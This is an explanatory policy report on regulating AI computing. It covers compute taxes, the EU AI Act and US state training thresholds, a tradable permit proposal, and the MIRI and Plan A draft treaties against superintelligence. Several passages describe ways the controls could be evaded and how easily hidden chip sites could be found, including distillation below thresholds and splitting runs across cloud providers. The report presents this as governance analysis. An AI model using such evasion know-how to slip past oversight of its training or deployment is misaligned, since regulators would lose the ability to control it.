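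Albrecht considers that possibility but finds it just as easy to argue for a subsidy, since cheaper computing may help companies invent things that benefit everyone. He distrusts both arguments because supporters can assert benefits or dangers without measuring them. Economists at least have estimates of the damage per ton of carbon dioxide.

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing a tax before deciding what it should accomplish. A tax meant to raise money works best when people change their behavior little, while a tax meant to reduce an activity works when people do less of it. Wyden's staff say their tax is meant to raise revenue and will not end data center construction. The chip duty is meant to bring factories to the United States. Casar wants his tax both to fund jobs and to reduce layoffs, but the more layoffs it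 prevents by discouraging the use of AI, the less it will collect.

These taxes would raise little revenue compared with the federal budget. Korinek told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark Albrecht quotes, that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". If AI companies sold $200 billion worth of taxed services a year, Casar's 3% rate would raise $6 billion. The federal deficit in fiscal year 2026 was $2 trillion, according to figures Akin cites.

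These taxes would also do little to slow the growth of AI computing. If developers' budgets stayed the same, a tax that raised the price of all AI chips by 25% would lead them to buy 20% fewer. The stock of chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so even after most chips in use had been bought at the higher price, the stock would reach any given size only about ten weeks later than without the tax. A 3% price increase would delay it by nine days, and a one-year delay would require an increase of about 230% on every chip. Developers might cut their budgets if prices rose that much, which would lengthen the delay, but they could also build abroad. The tax would fall just as heavily on a hospital's computing as on a dangerous training run.

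## Legal thresholds and proposed permits for training runs

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a threshold, which is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the EU and 10<sup>26</sup> in the two states. None of these laws charges for computing, caps it, or requires a developer to get permission before starting a run.

### Duties on developers

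The EU AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. Any company that offers one in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", such as a serious threat to public health or security. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists the developer's extra duties, which are to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

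Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the compute before the main training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can then contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. Safeguards don't count in this argument, because the Commission treats them as part of what the law already requires. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The developer has to produce the evidence, as with the American presumption about advanced chips.

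These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The July 2026 law that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses did not postpone these duties. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them.

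The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security and outside testing. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide those summaries and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules.

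California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its computing threshold covers later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles the Californian law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
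| Threshold | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as a presumption | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any developer offering such a model in the EU | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
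| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Position in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force | Due to start in January 2027 |

### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI estimates that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and only two had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, use these estimates to forecast the totals for the end of 2028. They expect between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, with a median of 81.

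If both totals grew at a steady rate from the 2025 estimate to the median forecast, there would be about 60 models above 10<sup>25</sup> and about 10 above 10<sup>26</sup> in December 2026. This is only interpolation, but it fits the little recent evidence there is. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

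Kumar and Manning first project that the computing power devoted to AI worldwide will grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into models for release in 2027 and 2028, then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as developers did from 2017 to 2023. The totals could overstate the number of regulated models, because some models will be available only in China and some image generators may fall outside the European definition. They could also understate it, because the database misses less prominent models and a company that modifies somebody else's model may acquire duties of its own.

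There are fewer developers than models, since the large developers release several models each. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

AI training is about as concentrated as the supply of fuel. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90% of the training compute in Kumar and Manning's data. There were at most 24 of these models, since each took at least 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP out of a combined 1.22 × 10<sup>26</sup>. But if 40% of AI computing goes into training released models, a rule covering 90% of that compute would cover only about 36% of AI computing, while Tsai's upstream carbon tax would cover about 76% of American emissions.

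A threshold could instead rise with the size of the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep the regulator's workload stable, but it would exempt models because somebody else had trained a bigger one. If the largest run reached 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, a new model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would be exempt, even if it had every capability that had worried the regulator two years before.

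### The same chips, training or serving

A developer can estimate training compute from its hardware. The Commission's formula is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* the peak speed of each chip and *U* the share of that speed the run achieves. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each can do 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100, and the run achieves 40% of that:

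100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

The run would pass the European threshold on its third day and the American ones after 29 days.

The developer could also estimate training compute from the model's design. Training many language models takes about six operations per parameter (a value that training adjusts) for each token of training data, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

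If the owner of the 100,000 chips spends the 90 days answering customers' questions with that model, no training threshold applies, even though the chips, the electricity and the FLOP are the same as before. Each token of an answer takes about 10<sup>12</sup> operations, so the chips could in principle produce 300 trillion tokens, though in practice memory would slow them down and they would produce fewer.

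Owners move chips between these uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" shared among research, model development, customers and internal use.

Coal's carbon becomes carbon dioxide in any boiler, but a packager that ships 100,000 chips cannot know whether they will train a model at all, let alone a dangerous one. Even a count of training FLOP doesn't show what a model can do. The Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a first sign that a model is general-purpose, yet its own examples include chess and weather forecasting models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that it would not treat as general-purpose, because each can do only a narrow set of tasks.

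### What weakens the count

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) cites methods that update only some of a model's connections during training, and argues that limits on FLOP are therefore futile. If algorithms halved the necessary compute every year, a model that needed 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2024 would need 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026 and would no longer fall under the EU's presumption.

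The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold to keep it current, but there are reasons both to lower it and to raise it. A regulator worried about what a model can do should lower it as algorithms improve. However, the Act targets models that match the most advanced ones, and those keep growing, which is a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Williams warned that politicians exempt favored groups more easily when a rule applies downstream, and this looks like an early case. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not promised an update.

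Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, leaves a larger gap. Suppose one company uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a model. A second company uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to generate training text with that model, then 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train a smaller model on the text. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company counts the 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP used for the text and the smaller model, but not the 10<sup>26</sup> used for the original. Its model stays below the threshold, though it may have picked up much of the original's ability. A company that distills its own model has less room to stay below the threshold, because the Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life.

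Splitting a run into pieces works less well under the guidelines as written. If a developer trains four models with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each and merges them, the guidelines add the four together and the total exceeds the threshold. But splitting is hard to detect. A developer could rent chips from four cloud companies, none of which would see more than a quarter of the work, and the Commission relies first on the developer's own estimate. *Data-Centric AI Governance* notes that most well-known commercial developers don't publish their FLOP figures, so outsiders can't easily check.

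The Commission also accepts an error of up to 30% in these estimates, so a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP may have used almost 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, whereas American export rules give more weight to operations on longer numbers.

Computing used after training is the hardest part to count. The European and Californian rules include fine-tuning by the original developer, but not the computing a model uses while it answers. A model given an hour to work on a problem can often solve more than the same model given ten seconds, even though its training compute is the same. Kumar and Manning also mention companies that build software around an existing model to extend what it can do. The European rules also exclude exploratory research that only teaches the developer's staff something, even if it makes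 the next run much more efficient.

For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that it should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The paper supports the AI Act's use of compute as an easy first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Sastry and colleagues similarly would leave small-scale computing alone and accept that some narrow but dangerous models need other rules.

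### Mansur's formula with dozens of developers

Mansur compares the links in a supply chain by adding up forgone abatement, monitoring, leakage and losses from credits. For AI, end-of-pipe abatement is anything a developer does to make a given amount of computing less dangerous, such as testing the model, filtering its training data, guarding it against theft or refusing certain requests. A charge on chips would give developers no incentive to take these measures, just as a charge on coal gives power plants no incentive to install scrubbers.

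The risk of a catastrophe could depend heavily on how a lab uses its chips, though estimates of the effect are largely guesswork. Gan models a lab that at first devotes 50% of its computing to more capable models, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Moving more of the customers' share to safety research early lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. All of these figures follow from assumed risks. A chip tax gives the lab no reason to make this shift, because it makes every use of the chips more expensive.

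Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 24 packagers and 30 developers, and each costs $10 million a year to monitor. The government wants to reduce the expected harm from AI by a certain amount. Developers could do this with safeguards for $1 billion a year. If the rule only limited chips, the reduction would have to come from less computing, which would cost society $4 billion in lost services. The $3 billion difference is the cost of forgone safety effort. Leakage costs $500 million under the chip rule, because Chinese factories expand, and $1.5 billion under the developer rule, because some developers train abroad or stay just under the threshold.

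A third option is to limit chips and give credits to developers with good safeguards. The government would then have to monitor both chip suppliers and developers. Nobody can measure prevented harm the way they can measure captured carbon dioxide, so the government might grant some credits by mistake. Suppose those mistakes cost $2 billion.

| Invented annual cost, $ million | Packagers | Developers | Packagers, with credits for developers |
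|---|---|---|---|
| Forgone safety effort | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring | 240 | 300 | 540 |
| Leakage damage | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Losses from credits | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 3,740 | 1,800 | 3,040 |

Choosing packagers over developers saves $60 million on monitoring, whereas choosing refineries over vehicles saved more than $24 billion in the gasoline example. Monitoring would reverse the ranking here only if it cost more than about $333 million a year per firm. Changes in the other entries could easily reverse it. The chip rule would be cheaper than the developer rule if safeguards turned out to do little, so that forgone safety effort cost less than about $1.06 billion. Credits would also be cheaper than the developer rule if their losses were below $760 million.

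The administrative argument that prevailed for gasoline therefore has little force here. Anyone who prefers to regulate chip factories has to argue that developers' safeguards are weak or that developers would evade the rule more readily than factories.

Monitoring could become harder in one respect, because the EU's duties last as long as the model does and the number of models keeps growing. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If 60 models were above the threshold, each person would cover fewer than two. If 165 were, each would cover between four and five, and evaluating even one advanced model can occupy a team. Money is unlikely to be the limit, since the fees needed to pay a few hundred specialists are small next to the cost of the training runs.

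A government could also use chips to enforce a rule on developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes selling the newest chips, which are scarce, only to companies that accept oversight. In the invented example this would reduce the $1.5 billion of leakage, but the government would have to monitor both ends of the chain. Sastry and colleagues discuss designing hardware to limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would make very large training runs impractical without affecting small jobs. They present this as an idea to explore rather than a tool that is ready to use.

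### Christoph's tradable permits

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed a permit market for training runs, modelled on carbon markets. A regulator would define which runs are high-stakes, using compute and other signs of capability, and cap the total computing available for them in each period. Developers would need permits for these runs and could trade them.

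His model is the EU's first carbon market. Governments issued too many permits, the price crashed and critics gave up on it. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that emissions covered by the market have since fallen by about 47%, though other policies, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, also contributed. He argues that AI has an even better unit to regulate than carbon, because cloud companies already meter and bill computing by the chip-hour.

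The proposal is distinctive in weighting permits by developer. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and a multiplier based on their findings would raise or lower the number of permits it needed. Suppose a permit covers 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and costs $500,000, and a run takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. At a multiplier of 1.5, the developer would need 450 permits, costing $225 million. If better safeguards lowered the multiplier to 0.8, it would need 240 permits, costing $120 million. It would therefore pay up to $105 million for those safeguards.

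In Mansur's notation, the multiplier takes the place of *r*, the fraction of the carbon that leaves the smokestack. This answers the main objection to a charge on computing, because a developer can lower its bill by making the run safer as well as smaller. But an evaluator would have to judge the multiplier, whereas *r* is measured by an instrument in the smokestack. A developer whose evaluator is too lenient pays too little and trains too much, like a firm with an inflated baseline. Developers would also look for lenient evaluators.

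The weighting also allows total computing to rise as multipliers fall, even if the number of permits stays the same. With 3,000 permits, developers that all had a multiplier of 1.5 could use a total of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If they all reached 0.8, they could use 3.75 × 10<sup>27</sup>. That is reasonable if the multipliers are right and the regulator wants to limit risk, but it would disappoint anyone who expected a fixed limit on computing.

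Setting the cap would be harder than it was for carbon. Europe's cap falls by 4.3% a year, and a regulator can predict next year's emissions fairly well. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If demand grew fourfold, a cap at last year's level would cut expected use by 75%, while a cap at twice the current level would not restrict use for six months. A small error in forecasting growth would produce either a surplus of permits, as in the first years of Europe's carbon market, or a sudden halt.

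The permit market would also have few buyers, unlike the carbon market that Cramton and Kerr described. In Kumar and Manning's data, a single run accounted for 46% of the year's training compute in 2020 and 15% in 2022. A developer of that size could buy extra permits to keep them from a rival. Christoph does not discuss this risk, although he complains that a handful of firms already dominate AI. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would help.

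Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating. In the example above, a developer that obtained the lower multiplier by fraud would save $105 million. If auditors caught one such fraud in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.05 billion to deter it. A maximum fine of 3% of turnover, as in the AI Act, would reach that sum only for companies with turnover of at least $35 billion.

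He acknowledges several of the difficulties. "Compute is not harm," he writes, and he wants permits to operate alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He expects it to be hard to decide which runs are high-stakes, to stop developers from splitting up their work to stay below the threshold, and to prevent governments from using the monitoring to spy on private companies. He replies that bank regulators face similar problems when they require more capital for riskier loans, and that an imperfect price is better than none.

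That reply is stronger for carbon than for computing. Even when Europe's permit price was too low, it pushed every plant to cut emissions, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A badly set multiplier could encourage unsafe training runs by making them look safe.

Christoph would also use auction revenue to pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries that have none. Developers would not have to repeat audits in countries that recognized one another's results. If only one country required permits, developers might move their training runs to countries that did not. They could then sell the finished models back to its citizens unless the rule, like the AI Act, also applied to models trained abroad.

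## Draft treaties that limit AI computing

Because developers can move their training runs abroad, several researchers have drafted global agreements. No government has adopted one. The two most detailed drafts begin with the United States and China and put obligations on chip plants, data centers and developers at the same time.

### The MIRI draft

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. To prevent this, MIRI's technical governance team wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with fifteen articles.

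The draft treaty mainly limits training compute. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the amount that triggers the EU's extra duties. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times the limit. Developers could use at most 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to retrain a model that predates the treaty. A run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, who would check the training code against a list of permitted techniques. Either inspector could refuse, even if the run were in France. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same three thresholds.

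Chip owners would have obligations too. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government had declared to the treaty's technical body. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' type, number and location. It would update the register every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision.

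Inspectors at these facilities could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than answering users does. The technical body could therefore require slow cables in a data center that is only supposed to run finished models.

Inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication through packaging to installation in a declared facility. Any chip plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production at a level that would let owners replace old chips and expand modestly.

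A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection. It would at first consist only of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would still have spies, as well as satellites and other remote sensing, which the draft forbids members to obstruct. If a project broke the ban, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data center.

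### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario known as Plan A. The project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without an agreement, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

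Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and make sure that every chip goes to a data center that both can audit. Developers could train only in audited clusters and would have to open their research to the other side. Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let AI become much more capable before development stops.

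In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, notes to a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox explain that each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, with no global regulator. They report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare. Monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Wyden's staff expected the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, and 1% of that would be $7 billion.

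| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training compute, some AI research and, if the council chooses, chip production | How capable the leading models become |
| Points of obligation | Chip plants, owners of clusters, developers | Chip suppliers, data centers, developers |
| Thresholds | Approval above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, ban above 10<sup>24</sup>; registration of clusters above 16 H100s | Pause at the level of top human experts |
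| Inspection | Inspectors and cameras on site, reruns of declared jobs, challenge inspections | Chip counts, data center audits, open research |
| Members | United States and China first, with the aim of including every state | United States and China first, then all countries with major AI programs or parts of the chip supply chain |
| End | No fixed date | Development resumes in 2040 |

Both drafts build on earlier proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews others, including a "pause button" that would combine FLOP caps, a chip registry and chips that need a license to run. The paper finds that these proposals depend on technology that isn't ready for the job,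 such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

### What each control catches

A limit on training runs doesn't stop runs that developers hide. A register of clusters helps inspectors find only the sites that owners have declared. Tracking chips from the factory catches new ones before anybody can hide them, but it misses chips sold earlier. MIRI's team argues that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total, and so disagrees with people who say the older chips don't matter because new ones will soon far outnumber them.

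The team calculates that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming realistic but efficient use. The other times in this table scale that figure up, and the last column gives the team's estimates of how easily authorities could find a site.

| H100s at a hidden site | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Could authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |
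| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Yes |

A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025 and could break the limit in less than two weeks. The team deliberately set the limit below the level at which it expects AI to become dangerous, so breaking it would not in itself be a disaster. To reach that level, the site would have to keep running, and each month would give inspectors, spies and whistleblowers another chance to find it.

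Better algorithms weaken all of these controls. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same safety margin, the size limit for unregistered clusters would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a ceiling on computing would not pause AI by itself, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models.

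The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make training general-purpose AI much more efficient, and research on faster AI chips. The team thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the training research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A carbon tax needs no such ban because it rewards engineers who get more energy from each ton of coal, whereas this treaty would have to stop engineers from getting more ability out of each FLOP.

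Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips for a while. If 1% of the 50 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2026 were outside the large data centers, that would be about 500,000. Rodriguez and Cox report that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. That is reassuring while the open projects are advancing, but they would not advance from 2035 to 2040.

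### Depending on the countries that make the chips

A country can tax carbon at its refineries, and tax imported fuel at its border, without other countries' permission. Its emissions cuts help the climate even if other countries do nothing, although leakage offsets some of the benefit. A treaty against superintelligence, by contrast, fails if one developer anywhere builds it. The MIRI team estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause that bound only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years.

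The two governments whose agreement matters most don't control most of the factories. They would depend on Taiwan for logic chips, South Korea for memory chips and the Netherlands for lithography machines. According to the MIRI team, probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC process used for most AI chips. Counting chips as they leave a few factories is attractive for the same reason that the Montreal Protocol counts the production and trade of ozone-depleting chemicals, but it depends on the cooperation of the governments that host those factories.

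*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that China and the members of NATO sign. That group includes the Netherlands but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. The treaty could ban large training runs in the countries that do most of them, but it would need help from governments outside the treaty to limit chip production.

Those governments could use their position to bargain. Taiwan might ask for security guarantees before admitting inspectors, and South Korea might ask for compensation for lost sales. A moderate limit could even benefit them, as the proposed treaty on fossil fuel extraction might benefit oil producers. If a cap cut sales of AI chips by 20% and scarcity raised the price by 30%, revenue would rise by 4%, but a complete halt would bring no such gain.

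The MIRI draft gives these countries little say. The United States and China could cap chip production in Taiwan and South Korea, neither of which would have a vote on the initial council. The council would also have to approve every sale of AI chipmaking equipment by consensus, so China could stop ASML from shipping a machine to TSMC's plants in Arizona. Countries with special leverage might join the council later.

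Leaving would also hurt the chipmaking countries most, because a country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Brazil might lose some data centers, but Taiwan would lose its leading chip plants. Chipmaking countries therefore have more reason than others to hesitate before joining.

Taiwan's legal status is a further obstacle, since China claims the island and would object to signing a treaty alongside it as a state. The MIRI team notes that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and that it allows international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. Taiwan could accept inspections of its chip plants in the same way.

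Data centers are spread across many more countries than chip factories are, so a register of computing clusters needs more members than a limit on chip production does. But most of those countries cannot make their own advanced chips. The MIRI draft would generally deny countries outside the treaty AI chips and the equipment to make them, so a government that wanted new chips would have to join and register its clusters. Controlling the factories would therefore help enforce the rules on data centers.

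### How quickly each control works

Developers could stop a training run on the day a ban took effect, but other countries would need longer to confirm this. The MIRI team thinks authorities could locate the largest data centers within days or weeks. Moving chips out of smaller sites could take much of the 120 days, partly because some declared facilities would need more space.

A limit on production would work far more slowly, because nearly all the chips already in use would keep running for years, and chips already partway through production would add to them. At the average production rate for 2026, about 16 weeks' output, or 11 million H100 equivalents, would still reach buyers if the fabs stopped. If the packagers stopped instead, about 8 weeks' output, or 5 million, would still reach them.

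Tools that would let inspectors monitor chips remotely are further away. The MIRI team cites a 2024 estimate that tools able to withstand secret tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and the team had seen little progress since. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned online summary, gives one to two years for Plan A. Until these tools exist, the MIRI draft relies on inspectors on site, and owners would have to switch off any AI hardware that the inspectors couldn't check.

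### Peaceful uses

A production limit makes chips scarcer for everyone, including hospitals and weather services. The MIRI team considered banning production altogether but chose to monitor data centers instead, because monitoring would preserve most of the benefits of existing AI. People could keep using current chatbots, and companies would still own their chips. A small laboratory with a few H100s would not have to register them.

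The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. These exemptions resemble the tax credit for asphalt, except that the United States or China could veto each one. An American company might object to China deciding whether it can train a medical model.

A developer planning a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would have to show the technical body all its code and training data, under rules against copying. Military data centers could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, although the MIRI team acknowledges that different treatment might look unfair. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

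The arrangement also depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, the MIRI team thought these models were not obviously capable enough to do research that would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. If somebody trained a model that could, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked it to do, which the team expects to be harder than detecting a training run.

### Lifting a limit and breaking one

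Controls that are easier to lift are also easier to break. If a treaty banned only large training runs, the chips would still exist and a developer could start again within hours. If it closed the chip plants and destroyed the chips, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but so would everyone else once the danger had passed. The MIRI team wasn't convinced that the extra warning time was worth losing so many useful services.

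Its draft has no end date. The team suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and governments have strong protections against misuse. Loosening the treaty would need the consent of both the United States and China. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but other members could still attack its AI projects if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals plan for restrictions to end because a broad restriction gives up the benefits of better AI.

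Plan A would let computing power grow during the agreement, but if the deal collapsed, the chips added since it began would be destroyed. Each country might hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips. Alternatively, according to the podcast notes, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Companies would have to accept that a foreign government could wipe out their investment, perhaps by mistake.

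Gan calculates how long a pause could last before it became too easy to cheat. In the model, one country is six months behind the other, and both stop advancing. If the follower secretly resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But chips keep accumulating meanwhile and computing power doubles every six months, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months.

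The less time a country has to respond, the more it has to spend on monitoring to deter cheating. Gan finds that both countries would gain from the agreement until month 19, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they would gain until month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never work. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

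Gan calls the example illustrative, and its figures come from assumed costs and benefits, so the timing of the problem is less certain than its cause. At Gan's growth rate, computing power would increase about a thousandfold in five years. Limiting chip production during a pause would therefore leave more time to respond and could make a ban on training last longer.

### Registration or no limits at all

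Among people who want a treaty, the main alternative to cutting AI chip production is to register data centers and inspect what happens inside them. Supporters of registration can point out that most AI data centers are large, that monitoring them costs little compared with building them, and that they could keep providing valuable services. The MIRI team adds that closed factories would still need inspectors to check that they had stopped making AI chips.

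Others reject limits altogether. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, criticized Plan A because they don't believe superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, countries that signed a treaty would give up large benefits to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Kokotajlo replied that his group was "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to get the benefits.

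In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) oppose an arms-control-style deal between the United States and China for now. They recommend that officials exchange technical advice on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, and leave export controls off the agenda. A treaty on computing could hardly avoid export controls, because the United States is trying to keep its best chips out of China, while both draft treaties would let China keep chips in return for inspections.

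The MIRI team acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI under its treaty, that the treaty might leak sensitive information, and that it would create powers authoritarian governments could abuse. The team responds that a private company with a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Only readers who think someone is likely to build one soon will find this convincing.

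### Government positions in December 2026

Neither the United States nor China has endorsed a limit on AI computing. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, but the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where China uses "AI".

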